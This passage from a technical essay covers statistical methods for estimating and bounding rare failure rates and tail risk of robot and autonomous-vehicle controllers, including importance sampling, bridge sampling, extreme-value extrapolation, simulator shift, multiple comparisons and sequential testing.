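| Scheme | Van | Low sun | Ordinary | Variance per run | Runs for a 10% standard error |
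|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.001 | 99,900 |
| Balanced | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.0000012 | 123 |
| Van only | 90% | 0.01% | 9.99% | 0.005 | 500,000 |

The balanced scheme needs about 800 times fewer runs than plain sampling. The van-only scheme, which a tester might pick after hearing about the van but not the sun, is five times worse than plain sampling, and the tester probably won't notice. In 95% of 1,000-run tests, no contact occurs in low sun. The estimate is then about 0.05%, half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 0.002%. In the other 5%, one contact in low sun carries a weight of 10 and pushes the estimate to about 1%, ten times the true rate. These errors cancel on average over many tests, but a tester who runs only one will probably underestimate the failure rate.

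Drawing half the runs from the operating distribution and half from the chosen scheme partly fixes this. No weight can then exceed 2, so the variance is never much more than twice that of plain sampling, and the finite-sample bounds for costs with a known limit apply with M = 2. But the combined runs can still miss the failure mode that the scheme leaves out. If half come from the van-only scheme, 1,000 runs miss every low-sun contact 76% of the time, and the saving over plain sampling shrinks to 9%.

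The balanced scheme's saving also depends on ordinary conditions being safe, which the tester may not know. A test of 1,000 balanced runs includes only about 100 ordinary ones. If none of them fails, the ordinary failure rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, thirty times robot D's total failure rate. A bound that must hold for every possible robot can't reliably go much lower. With 1,000 plain runs and one contact, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.47%. So importance sampling gives a far better estimate here but a worse guarantee, because the estimate relies on prior knowledge about where failures occur.

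The best possible h contains only failures, in their natural proportions. Every run then has weight q and the variance is zero, but the tester would have to know q already to construct this h. The cross-entropy method approximates it in rounds, each time refitting a simple family of distributions to the worst runs. Like a human tester, it can settle on the van.

To work around the shortage of fatal crashes, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in the drivers' place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are informative about the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause, but, in a limitation similar to that of the van-only scheme, the sample could not include failures that only a computer would make.

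### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling needs a good guess at h. Multilevel splitting instead works towards the rare event in stages. If contact happens once in a million runs, the tester can choose five decreasing clearances so that a tenth of runs come within the first, a tenth of those come within the second, and so on down to contact. The contact rate is the product of these six fractions, each of which is about 0.1 and easy to measure.

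1. Run 1,000 trials and keep the 100 or so that came within the first clearance.
2. Copy these at random until there are 1,000 again.
3. Make small random changes to the conditions of each copy and rerun it. Reject any change that takes the robot back outside the clearance, and accept or reject the others by a rule that preserves the proportions of the operating distribution.
4. Measure the fraction of the new runs that came within the second clearance, and repeat.

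If the runs at each stage were independent, each fraction would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The six variances add up to 0.054, which gives a relative standard error of 23%. A plain test would need about 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy. If step 3 takes ten changes per copy, each with its own simulation, splitting needs 51,000 simulations, about 360 times fewer.

### Bridge sampling

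In 2020, Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard cut-offs with gradual ones. In terms of a cost X that counts as failure at s or above, each stage draws conditions with probability proportional to

p(x) · e^(−b · max(s − X, 0))

At b = 0 this is the operating distribution. As b grows, runs that do not fail become less likely, until only failures remain. Because the transition is smooth, the algorithm can use the gradient of the cost, which points in the direction in which a small change of conditions would make the run worse.

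1. Draw N conditions from the operating distribution and run them.
2. Raise b as far as possible without reducing the average extra factor below a preset fraction. This fraction sets how quickly the algorithm moves into the tail.
3. Redraw N conditions from the current ones, favouring those with a high factor.
4. Move each condition by T steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the condition as a rolling ball, so that both the operating distribution and the gradient of the cost guide it.
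5. Train a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, to map the new conditions onto a standard normal distribution.
6. Estimate how much total probability the new stage retains from the previous one.
7. Repeat from step 2 until a preset share of runs fail. Multiply the ratios from step 6 together, then multiply by the share that failed.

The name comes from step 6. Let ρ be the formula above at the old b, and ρ′ the same formula at the new b. The total of ρ′ divided by the total of ρ equals the average of √(ρ′/ρ) over the old conditions divided by the average of √(ρ/ρ′) over the new ones. The estimate uses both batches and is accurate if they overlap. The flow in step 5 increases the overlap by mapping both batches onto nearly the same distribution, and training it requires no extra simulations.

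Sinha and colleagues compared four methods on six problems. For each problem, they gave every method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table gives the mean squared relative error over ten trials.

| Problem | Failure rate | Plain | Splitting | Bridge, no flow | Bridge with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional formula | 0.0000036 | 1.182 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
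| MountainCar | 0.000016 | 0.241 | 0.542 | 0.386 | 0.095 |
| Rocket 1 | 0.000023 | 1.104 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 0.00024 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 0.000025 | 1.087 | 1.021 | 0.903 | 0.229 |
| WorldModelRacer | 0.0000095 | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.122 |

The squared error of plain sampling is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so dividing the plain-sampling column by the last column gives the factor by which the number of runs can be reduced for the same error. This factor is about 230 for the two-dimensional formula and 108 for the first rocket, but only 11 for the second rocket, 8 and 5 for the two simulated racing cars, and 2.6 for MountainCar, in which a small car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill.

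Compared with the theoretical error of plain sampling on MountainCar, splitting does about as well, and bridge sampling with a flow reduces the squared error by a factor of at least 6.6. In the measured figures, splitting looks worse than plain sampling, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the awkward shape of the failure region. But with at most 100,000 runs and a failure rate of 0.000016, the expected squared error of plain sampling is at least 0.62. The measured 0.241 was therefore lucky, which can easily happen in ten trials.

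Other researchers had formally verified MountainCar's neural-network controller for a range of starting positions, always with the car at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed in 16 runs per million. These failures don't contradict the proof, because it covered only starts at rest.

The two racing cars have nearly the same average scores, 903 and 899, but one has a catastrophic run about 2.6 times as often as the other. At the most extreme scores, plain sampling could not tell the cars apart with the same simulation budget as bridge sampling. The rockets had to land within 15 metres of a target in gusty wind, and only bridge sampling showed with confidence that even the better design failed more often than the allowed one in 100,000.

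To check the estimates, the researchers made 50 million plain runs each for MountainCar and the rockets. They could make only 2 million for the racing cars, because each run takes up to a minute. At the lower of the two failure rates, 2 million runs contain about 19 failures, so the reference value has a standard error of about 23%. For these two cars, the table therefore shows only how much the estimates varied, not how far they were from the true failure rate. This kind of check is possible only for moderately rare events, because at one failure in 100 million, where the method would be most valuable, it would take too many plain runs.

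Sinha and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N and that the advantage over plain sampling grows as failures become rarer. Both results hold in the limit of many samples and long chains of moves, but they don't show how many samples or moves are enough for a particular simulator. With Robot D, for example, an initial batch of 1,000 conditions contains no low-sun situation 37% of the time. The later stages may then never reach the low-sun situation if no series of gradually worsening runs leads to it from the van situation, and the result will still look precise. Repeating the algorithm with new random numbers helps, but several repeats can miss the same region.

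### Extrapolating the tail

Importance sampling, splitting and bridge sampling all need a simulator that the tester can steer. Extreme value theory works with a fixed set of costs. It rests on a theorem that Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s. For a wide class of continuous distributions, the amount by which a cost exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

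P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines how large typical excesses are, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. The tail is heavier and has no upper limit when ξ is positive, and it ends at u − σ/ξ when ξ is negative.

The tester picks u, fits σ and ξ to the costs above it, and estimates the share ζ of runs that exceed u. For a tail fraction α smaller than ζ, solving for the cost that a share α of runs exceed gives

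VaR = u + (σ/ξ) · ((ζ/α)^ξ − 1)

The excess above VaR follows the same kind of distribution with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξ(VaR − u). The average of a generalised Pareto distribution is its scale divided by 1 − ξ, so

CVaR = VaR + (σ + ξ(VaR − u)) / (1 − ξ)

This requires ξ < 1. At ξ = 1 or above, the tail is so heavy that its average is infinite.

Suppose 200 out of 10,000 runs of a robot end with a repair bill of more than 1,000 dollars, and the fitted scale is 500 dollars. For the worst 0.1% of runs, the results depend strongly on the shape:

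| Shape ξ | VaR at α = 0.001 | CVaR at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,498 | $2,998 |
| 0.2 | $3,051 | $4,189 |
| 0.4 | $3,893 | $6,655 |
| 0.9 | $8,679 | $82,793 |

With 200 excesses and a fitted shape of 0.2, the standard error of ξ is about 0.085, so the data are roughly compatible with anything from just above 0 to almost 0.4. (A high estimate of ξ tends to come with a low estimate of σ, which makes the resulting range of CVaRs somewhat narrower than the table suggests.)

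A confidence interval from such a fit is only approximate, and it requires many excesses and a threshold u at which the generalised Pareto formula is already accurate. The second requirement is more troublesome because the theorem does not specify how high u must be. Suppose the robot also catches fire in one run out of 20,000, at a cost of a million dollars. A test of 10,000 runs has a 61% chance of containing no fire, in which case the fitted CVaR would still be about 4,189 dollars, even though the fires add 50,000 dollars to the true value. No reanalysis of those 10,000 costs would reveal the error, for the same reason that no method can bound the CVaR of an unlimited cost from runs alone. The fit replaces the assumed cost limit M with an assumed tail formula, which is harder to verify.

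Robot costs can also violate the theorem's conditions. Robot A's costs take only four values, so the distribution of excesses over a threshold never approaches a smooth curve. When the fitted ξ is negative, the endpoint u − σ/ξ is a reliable estimate of the worst case only if the most severe runs belong to the same family as the rest.

### From near misses to collisions

This kind of extrapolation is most tempting for near misses, since a car has thousands of them for every crash. Traffic engineers measure near misses with quantities such as time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed, and post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the next arriving there. A tester can take the negative of either time, so that a collision has a value of zero or more, then fit the tail to the close calls and estimate the probability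 of reaching zero.

Say a car has 100,000 encounters with other road users, 500 of them with a gap of less than one second, and the fitted scale is 0.2 seconds. The estimated collision rate is then 0.005 × (1 + 5ξ)^(−1/ξ):

| Shape ξ | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 30,000 encounters |
| −0.05 | 1 in 63,000 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 205,000 |
| −0.15 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| −0.2 or lower | never |

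If the fitted shape is −0.1, its standard error is about 0.04, so the rows immediately above and below are hard to rule out. Their estimates differ by a factor of 33. One row further down, the model gives a crash probability of zero.

Such estimates are worth accepting mainly because the alternatives are worse. Kalra and Paddock show that test driving cannot establish an autonomous vehicle's safety before deployment, yet someone still has to decide whether to deploy it. Other fields extrapolate when they have to. Dutch engineers designed sea defences for a storm surge expected once in 10,000 years using only about a century of tide records. It would also be unreasonable to discard 500 close calls as safety evidence because none of them was a collision.

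The best objection to extrapolating from near misses is that collisions may not be more extreme outcomes of the same process. A storm surge that is 10% higher needs somewhat stronger wind. Similarly, a car that sees a pedestrian late and brakes hard has a near miss, and would have had a collision if it had seen them slightly later, so extrapolation makes sense there. But a car whose software doesn't recognise the pedestrian at all passes harmlessly or hits them, depending on where they are, so its near misses are weak evidence of how often the software fails this way. Near misses also partly reflect driving style, since a system that controls its position precisely may routinely leave small gaps and seldom hit anything.

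Waymo's figures allow a rough check of a related assumption, that milder events predict more severe ones. Its fleet had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. If serious crashes had been reduced by the same proportion, the fleet would have had about 10 instead of about 3, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Extrapolating from injury crashes would therefore have overestimated serious ones. One likely reason is that the fleet has a different mix of crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of its injury crashes but only about a sixth of the benchmark's, because the fleet had 96% fewer intersection crashes but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. The ratio of deaths to injuries among human drivers therefore may not hold for Waymo, and another extrapolation could underestimate the risk.

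Extrapolation seems defensible for comparing two versions of the same system or deciding where to test next, but it needs more support as evidence for an absolute failure rate. A developer can fit the tail to 10,000 simulated runs, predict how many of a million further runs will exceed a much higher severity threshold, and then make those runs. An accurate prediction shows that the formula works a hundred times further out in that simulator. The million runs also have a chance of including the fire. Extending the estimate to one event in 100 million miles requires an argument about the causes of crashes, along with monitoring after deployment. Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to persist even with better methods, and recommended regulations that adapt as experience accumulates.

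## Does the bound survive a change of environment, of controller or of test length?

A distribution-free bound doesn't require the tester to assume a shape for the tail, but it depends on how the tester ran the test. The runs must come from the conditions of real use, and the tester must choose the controller and the number of runs before seeing any results. Developers often break these rules by testing in imperfect simulators, choosing among controllers based on their test results, or stopping when the results look good. The guarantee can still hold in each case, but only with a correction that requires more runs or raises the bound.

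### A simulator that is too kind

Suppose robot A touches people in 1% of simulated runs but in 2% of real ones, because some runs that are clean in the simulator end in contact on the street. The worst 5% of real runs then consist of the 2% with contact, 2% with a cost of 0.5 and 1% with a cost of 0.2. The real CVaR is 0.64, compared with 0.48 in the simulator.

Vincent and colleagues measure such a mismatch by the largest amount by which the simulator overstates the probability of staying at or below some cost:

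κ = sup over x of { P(X_sim ≤ x) − P(X_real ≤ x) }

Statisticians call this a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. In the example, the simulator overstates the probability by 0.01 at every cost from 0 up to 1, so κ is 0.01. If the real world is milder than the simulator at every cost, κ is 0, because a shift in that direction does no harm.

A tester who knows an upper limit on κ can bound the real VaR at tail fraction α by bounding the simulator's VaR at α − κ. If v is the simulator's VaR at α − κ, the simulated cost is at most v with probability at least 1 − α + κ, so the real cost is at most v with probability at least 1 − α. With α = δ = 0.05, this takes at least 74 runs for κ = 0.01 and 149 for κ = 0.03, instead of 59. Once κ reaches 0.05, no number of simulated runs gives a VaR bound. For a failure rate, the tester adds κ to the Clopper–Pearson bound, so with κ = 0.01, 100 runs without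 a failure give an upper bound of 3.95% instead of 2.95%.

To repair the CVaR bound, replace the DKW gap g with g + κ. The basic bound moves a share g of the lowest-cost runs to the cost limit M to allow for sampling error, and the repaired bound moves a further share κ to allow for simulator error. With 10,000 representative runs of robot A and κ = 0.01, the share at M is 0.0222. The remaining 0.0278 of the tail consists of the 1% of runs that cost 1 and 1.78% that cost 0.5. The bound rises from 0.676 to 0.822.

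With unlimited runs, the bound would fall to 0.64. That is exactly the real CVaR in the example, so a tester who knows only κ cannot get a better bound. At κ = 0.04, the bound is 1 no matter how many runs the tester makes.

### More runs make an unrepaired bound more fragile

Vincent and colleagues also calculate how the confidence changes if the tester ignores the shift. The table shows their formula applied to the binomial rule for VaR at α = δ = 0.05, with the most harmful shift of size 0.01.

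| Runs | Error rate without a shift | Error rate with κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 5% | over 99% |

Extra runs bring the bound closer to the simulator's VaR, which is lower than the real VaR. With 59 runs, the bound is usually high enough to cover both. As Vincent and colleagues point out, this isn't a reason to prefer small tests or loose bounds, since a tester who expects a shift can allow for it explicitly.

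The DKW bound on CVaR behaves similarly. Its error rate under a shift is at most e^(−2n(g − κ)²), so at 10,000 runs a κ of only 0.005 raises the limit from 5% to 35%. (The condition printed with this formula is too generous. The underlying inequality requires the resulting error rate to be at most 0.5, and the printed condition allows values above 0.9.)

Vincent and colleagues tested the VaR formula on the Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They treated one version of the simulator as the test and others as the real world. The versions differed only in how widely the runner's starting state varied. They computed 1,000 bounds from the test version and compared them with the VaR in each of the other versions, estimated from 10,000 runs. The bounds failed more often when the starting state varied more than in the test, and less often when it varied less. In every case they held at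 least as often as the formula predicted.

The formula was pessimistic for the milder versions because κ covers the whole distribution. A narrower spread of starting states can make both very good and very bad runs rarer, and the loss of very good runs makes κ positive even though it doesn't affect the high-cost tail. A tester who can bound the shift only at high costs can use that smaller bound in place of κ.

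In a second experiment, on the four-legged Ant, the researchers computed failure-rate bounds that allowed for a κ of 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. The bounds held with their stated confidence whenever the actual increase in the failure rate was within the allowance. They created each shift themselves, so neither experiment shows how large κ is between a simulator and a physical robot.

### Limiting how far two runs can drift apart

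Cleaveland and colleagues take a different approach. They compare the simulated and the real system run by run, imagining that both start from the same state and experience corresponding random events. If the two paths are never more than a distance Δ apart, the robustness score, which is itself a distance, differs by at most Δ. The cost of every run then rises by at most Δ, and so does the risk:

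risk of the real system ≤ risk of the simulated system + Δ

The increase in risk is called the *risk verification gap*. The argument requires only that the risk measure be monotone and translation invariant, so it works for VaR, CVaR and EVaR. It also implies that if one controller's risk is at least 2Δ lower than another's in the simulator, its risk is no higher than the other's in the real system.

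Δ and κ suit different faults. Suppose a miscalibrated sensor makes robot A pass people five centimetres closer than in the simulator whenever it comes within a metre of them. Each of these runs costs up to 0.05 more, so CVaR rises to at most 0.53. But 7% of runs now cost 0.25 instead of 0.2, so κ is 0.07, which is too large for the shift-tolerant bound to be useful. With the extra 1% of contacts, κ is only 0.01 and the shift-tolerant bound is useful, but a clean run that now ends in contact costs 1 more, so Δ is 1, which is too large to give a useful bound.

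Cleaveland and colleagues give two ways to calculate Δ from the system's equations, both for a real system that differs from the model only in its noise. The first uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how strongly the motion, the sensors and the controller can amplify a difference in their inputs. Combining them gives

Δ(t + 1) ≤ a·Δ(t) + b

where a is the amplification in one time step and b is the new discrepancy that the noise can add. If a is 1.1 and b is one millimetre, the limit after 150 steps is about 16 kilometres. If a is 0.9, it never exceeds one centimetre. For most robots a is above 1, so this calculation is useful only over a few steps.

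The other way is to show that the system is *incrementally input-to-state stable*. If two runs of such a system face different disturbances, the distance between them has a bound that depends on how much the disturbances differ, not on how long the runs last. Every stable linear system has this property, but a robot that may pass an obstacle on either side does not. Cleaveland and colleagues concede that the property may seem a stringent assumption for a neural-network controller, though researchers are working on training methods that produce it.

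If neither calculation works, the tester can measure the largest distance between the two paths in each of many paired runs and treat it as a random variable Γ. For a subadditive risk measure, the real risk is at most the simulated risk plus the risk of Γ. Cleaveland and colleagues apply this rule to both VaR and CVaR, but VaR is not subadditive, so the real VaR can exceed this sum. A valid bound for VaR splits the tail fraction between the two terms. For example, the real VaR at a tail fraction of 0.05 is at most the sum of the simulated VaR and the VaR of Γ, each taken at 0.025.

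They tried the rule on their racing car, with 5,000 pairs of runs for each controller. In each pair, one run used the missing-ray sensor model and the other used the learned one.

| Controller | Measured CVaR, learned sensor | Bound from paired runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 2.53 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 0.152 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 0.106 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0.103 | 1.63 |

The bounds are 11 to 21 times as high as the measured values. One likely reason is that a car slightly further down the hallway counts as having diverged, even if it is just as far from the walls. For the underwater vehicle, the CVaR bounds ranged from 13.0 to 43.1, so even the two controllers with clearly negative measured risk did not pass.

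The bounds put the best two racing-car controllers in the same order as the measured risks. Cleaveland and colleagues say this holds for all the controllers, but controller 2 has the third-lowest measured risk and the highest bound, while controller 3 has the highest measured risk and the third-lowest bound.

They acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that anyone with enough runs of the real system to measure Γ could use those runs to estimate its risk directly. It may also be impossible to pair a simulator with a real street, whereas two simulators can be paired because they can share random numbers.

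### Where could κ come from?

Vincent and colleagues suggest choosing κ from past experience or estimating it by comparing simulated and real runs. A useful estimate takes many real runs. With 100 real runs, the DKW gap is 0.122, so even if the real costs matched the simulated ones perfectly, the tester could conclude only that κ is at most about 0.12, more than twice the tail fraction of 0.05. Reducing the gap to 0.01 takes 14,979 real runs.

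A tester with that many real runs doesn't need the simulator. The DKW bound computed directly from those runs is 0.64 for robot A, the same as the shift-tolerant bound for κ = 0.01 with unlimited simulation. In general, a κ estimated this way can't give a smaller bound than the real runs alone, because the estimate of κ already contains the real runs' sampling error, and the simulated runs add more.

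The simulator therefore helps only if κ comes from another source. For example, a company that had measured the gap for earlier robots in the same simulator, using thousands of real deliveries for each, might argue that the new robot's gap is no larger. This is an engineering argument rather than a statistical one, and it is stronger if the new robot has the same sensors and works in the same streets as the earlier ones.

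A shift confined to the tail is the kind most likely to go unnoticed. When robot A's contact rate doubles from 1% to 2%, its average cost rises from 0.034 to 0.044, an increase of less than one standard error in a test of 100 runs. In 40% of such tests, the real robot would touch someone at most once. Detecting the doubling 90% of the time takes roughly 1,200 real runs. Speeds, steering commands, typical clearances and other quantities that are easy to compare would still match the simulator.

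### Choosing the best of many controllers

A bound can also fail when it is used to select a controller, even if the simulator is perfect. Vincent and colleagues imagine a tester who runs a separate batch of tests on each of 100 identical controllers, computes a bound from each batch and selects the controller with the lowest bound. That controller is no safer than the others, but its bound comes from the luckiest batch and is probably too low.

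If 20 controllers are identical and each one's bound holds with exactly 95% probability, the lowest bound is correct only if all 20 are. This has probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. Identical controllers are the worst case. If the best controller's costs were always lower than the others', only its own bound would matter and the confidence would remain 95%. The tester doesn't know in advance which case applies.

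The repair is to demand more confidence from each bound. If each of m independent bounds has error rate δ′, all of them hold with probability at least (1 − δ′)^m. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives the Šidák correction:

δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

For 20 controllers and δ = 0.05, δ′ is 0.00256. Using the largest cost as a bound on VaR at α = 0.05 then takes 117 runs per controller instead of 59.

| Controllers | Error rate for each | Runs for each |
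|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 59 |
| 20 | 0.00256 | 117 |
| 100 | 0.00051 | 148 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 193 |

The number of runs needed per controller grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of controllers. Correcting for 20 controllers raises robot A's CVaR bound at 10,000 runs from 0.676 to 0.756.

Some testers give every controller the same set of random conditions, which makes the comparison fairer. The bounds are then no longer independent, so Vincent and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, δ′ = δ/m, which holds under any dependence. This adds very little testing. For 20 controllers, δ′ is 0.0025 and each controller still needs 117 runs.

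They demonstrated the problem on the Shadow Hand, a simulated robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom that has to turn over an egg. They made 20 plans for an egg of standard density and friction, then tested each plan in 30 runs with random density and friction. With α = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, they chose the plan with the lowest VaR bound and checked whether that bound held. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound held less than 80% of the time and the corrected bound held at least 80% of the time. The correction moves the bound from the seventh-highest of the 30 costs to the fourth-highest.

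Vincent and colleagues note that Cleaveland and colleagues discuss choosing the least risky controller without mentioning any correction for comparing several. If each of six controllers has a bound with 95% confidence, the confidence in the chosen controller's bound can fall to about 74%.

Choosing a controller first and testing it afterwards often takes fewer runs. The tester can compare the 20 controllers in any way, pick one, and bound its risk from 59 fresh runs. The bound needs no correction because those runs were not used to choose the controller. With 59 runs per controller in the first round, this takes 1,239 runs instead of 2,340. Fresh runs are also necessary if an engineer adjusted the controller after watching the earlier runs, since nobody can count how many alternatives the engineer would have tried. A tester who moves on to the runner-up after the winner fails its fresh test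 has to split δ between the two tests.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Extending a failed test with more runs pushes the error rate above δ, and checking the bound after every run raises it further. Suppose a robot fails in exactly 5% of runs, and the tester stops as soon as the Clopper–Pearson bound falls to 5%. The robot then has an 11.7% chance of passing within 181 runs, and it is certain to pass eventually if the tester sets no limit on the number of runs.

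Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, describe this as a danger for robot laboratories, where each trial takes human effort and results arrive one at a time. In their simulations, Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing two success rates, exceeded its permitted error rate when they applied it repeatedly as data came in.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds, one computed after each run, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and the latest bound is still correct with at least that probability.

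The largest observed cost remains a valid bound on VaR if testing continues, because it never falls as runs accumulate. If it has reached the true VaR after 59 runs, it cannot drop below it later. Bounds that can fall need an explicit allowance for repeated checks. A simple method is to compute the bound only after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 runs and so on, with error rates of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which never add up to more than δ. At 8,000 representative runs, this method gives a DKW bound of 0.784 for robot A, compared with 0.699 for a tester who had planned 8,000 runs.

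### Betting against an unsafe system

A more efficient method treats the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the robot fails in at least 5% of runs. Each success multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure leaves a fifth of it. If the claim is true, the expected amount after each run is no more than the amount before it, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore accept the robot as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars, and the probability of wrongly accepting it is at most 5%, however many runs the test takes.

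With these stakes, a robot passes after 73 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 40 runs. A robot that fails 1% of the time passes eventually, after about 120 runs on average. The fixed 181-run test passes the same robot 96% of the time. A robot that fails 3% of the time also meets the requirement, but these stakes lose money on it in the long run, so it may never pass. A confidence sequence for the failure rate comes from placing such bets against every possible rate at once and ruling out each rate whose bet reaches 20 dollars.

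The method can also test CVaR. In the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, the average of z + max(X − z, 0)/α is never below CVaR, whatever the value of z. If the tester fixes z beforehand, showing that this average is below a pass mark shows the same for CVaR. Take z = 0.2, α = 0.05 and a pass mark of 0.6. The average excess over 0.2 then has to be below 0.02, and the tester can multiply the money after each run by

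1 + λ(0.02 − max(X − 0.2, 0))

where λ is the stake. With λ = 1.2, robot B passes after about 150 runs on average. Robot A needs a smaller stake, because a contact would otherwise take almost all the money. With λ = 0.5 it passes after about 1,800 runs on average. The DKW bound takes about 3,300 representative runs of B and 26,600 of A to fall to 0.6.

Part of that advantage comes from choosing z and λ using the robots' true percentages. A tester who doesn't know them can adjust the stake as results come in, as long as each stake depends only on earlier runs. A poor choice slows the test but never makes it invalid.

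### How many trials it takes to compare two robots

The published robot experiments compare average performance rather than tail risk. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues developed STEP, a sequential test for success rates. The tester sets a maximum number of trials beforehand, and an optimiser determines whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues compared STEP with SAVI (safe anytime-valid inference), a family of tests built on betting that do not require a maximum number of trials.

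| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per side, STEP | Trials per side, SAVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late version | 56% and 92% | 19 | 20 |
| Cleaning a spill, new and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 | 7 |
| Carrot on plate, two models | 68% and 76% | undecided after 100 | undecided after 100 |
| Eggplant in basket, two models, simulated | 40% and 56% | 131 | 192 |
| Stacking cubes, two models, simulated | 0% and 3% | 225 | 329 |

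The permitted error rate was 5% for the three physical tasks and 1% for the simulated ones. Sequential testing saves most of the planned trials when the difference is large. It can't resolve a difference of eight percentage points in 100 trials, and in that case it names no winner. STEP does better than SAVI in the harder simulated tasks because SAVI has to allow for testing that continues without limit.

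*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting approach to any score with known limits, such as the fraction of a task that the robot completes. After each pair of trials, its method, N-SCORE, multiplies the money by one plus a stake times the difference in scores. On five physical tasks with a planned total of 500 trials, N-SCORE used 286 trials with partial credit before every comparison had either reached a decision or used up its planned trials. STEP, which uses only success or failure, took 376. As with robustness scores, recording how well a run went gives more information than recording a pass or fail. The 43% saving over the full plan is less meaningful than the saving over STEP, because the researchers describe the planned 50 trials per side as an arbitrary choice.

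(The theorem on N-SCORE's error rate, as printed, limits the probability that the new robot is no better given that the test declared it better. The proof limits the reverse, the probability of declaring it better when it is not. The difference is the same as between δ and the share of accepted systems that are unsafe.)

A laboratory that compares several robot controllers has to deal with both early stopping and multiple comparisons. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks groups of controllers with sequential tests and reallocates the permitted error among the comparisons. It can also use simulation results to guide the physical trials, and its rankings remain valid with a finite number of trials.

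### Runs that share a cause

None of these corrections helps if the runs are not independent. Suppose the pavement is wet on 6% of days, and a robot collides in every run on a wet day and never on a dry one. Its failure rate is 6%, but all runs on the same day have the same outcome, so the effective sample size is the number of days. A tester who makes all 59 runs on one day has a 94% chance of seeing no collision and wrongly concluding that the rate is below 5%. The chance of seeing no collision falls to 54% if the runs are spread evenly over ten days, and to 2.6% with one run a day for 59 days.

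Similarly, if a simulator accidentally reuses 100 random seeds, 10,000 runs may contain only 100 different ones. When comparing two controllers on a physical robot, the tester can alternate them so that both face the same gradual wear and battery drain, but this doesn't protect a bound on a single controller from those effects.

Snyder and colleagues warn that anytime-valid tests "rely crucially on i.i.d. evaluation data", meaning independent runs from one fixed distribution. The towel experiment shows how hard this is to achieve in a laboratory. Snyder and colleagues report that the 50 trials of each version consisted of five chosen starting arrangements, each repeated ten times. The result is good evidence about those five arrangements but much weaker evidence about towels in general, because repeating the five would never reveal a sixth on which the later version always fails.

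The safest fix is to treat each day, or each starting arrangement, as one observation. The tester can draw 59 days at random, make one run on each, and apply the usual bound. Extra runs on the same day can still help find faults, but they do not count towards the 59.

### After a software update

A bound applies only to the version tested. If a company updates its software every month and retests each version at δ = 0.05, the chance of wrongly passing at least one of ten unsafe versions can reach 40%. To keep the chance of any wrong pass below 5% over any number of versions, the company can give the k-th version an error rate of δ/(k(k + 1)). At α = 0.05, the first version then needs 72 runs, the tenth 151 and the hundredth 239.

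For a small update, the company may be able to reuse the old test. It runs the old and new versions in the simulator under identical random conditions and counts how often the new version has a higher cost. The shift κ between the versions is at most the share of runs that get worse, because only those runs can make the new version exceed a given cost more often than the old one. This κ is easy to measure, unlike the κ between a simulator and a street.

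If none of 1,000 paired runs gets worse, κ is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. Combining this limit with the original 10,000 runs of robot A gives a CVaR bound of 0.724 for the new version, with at least 90% confidence overall. A fresh test of 1,000 runs would give a bound of 0.987 at 95% confidence. If five of the 1,000 paired runs get worse, the limit on κ is about 1% and the CVaR bound is 0.83.

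Almost any update changes every run slightly, so counting every increase would make κ useless. The tester can instead choose a tolerance beforehand, say 0.01, count only the runs that get worse by more than that, and add 0.01 to the final bound. The paired runs should use fresh random conditions, because engineers who wrote the update to fix failures in the old test have made sure those runs improve.

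The 20 trials that distinguished the early and late towel-folding versions show that the newer version succeeds more often on average, but its rare failures could still be worse. A comparison inside the simulator covers only the change in software. If the update alters how the robot uses its camera, the gap between simulator and street may also change, and the two values of κ add up.

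## Can language models and software agents be assessed in the same way?

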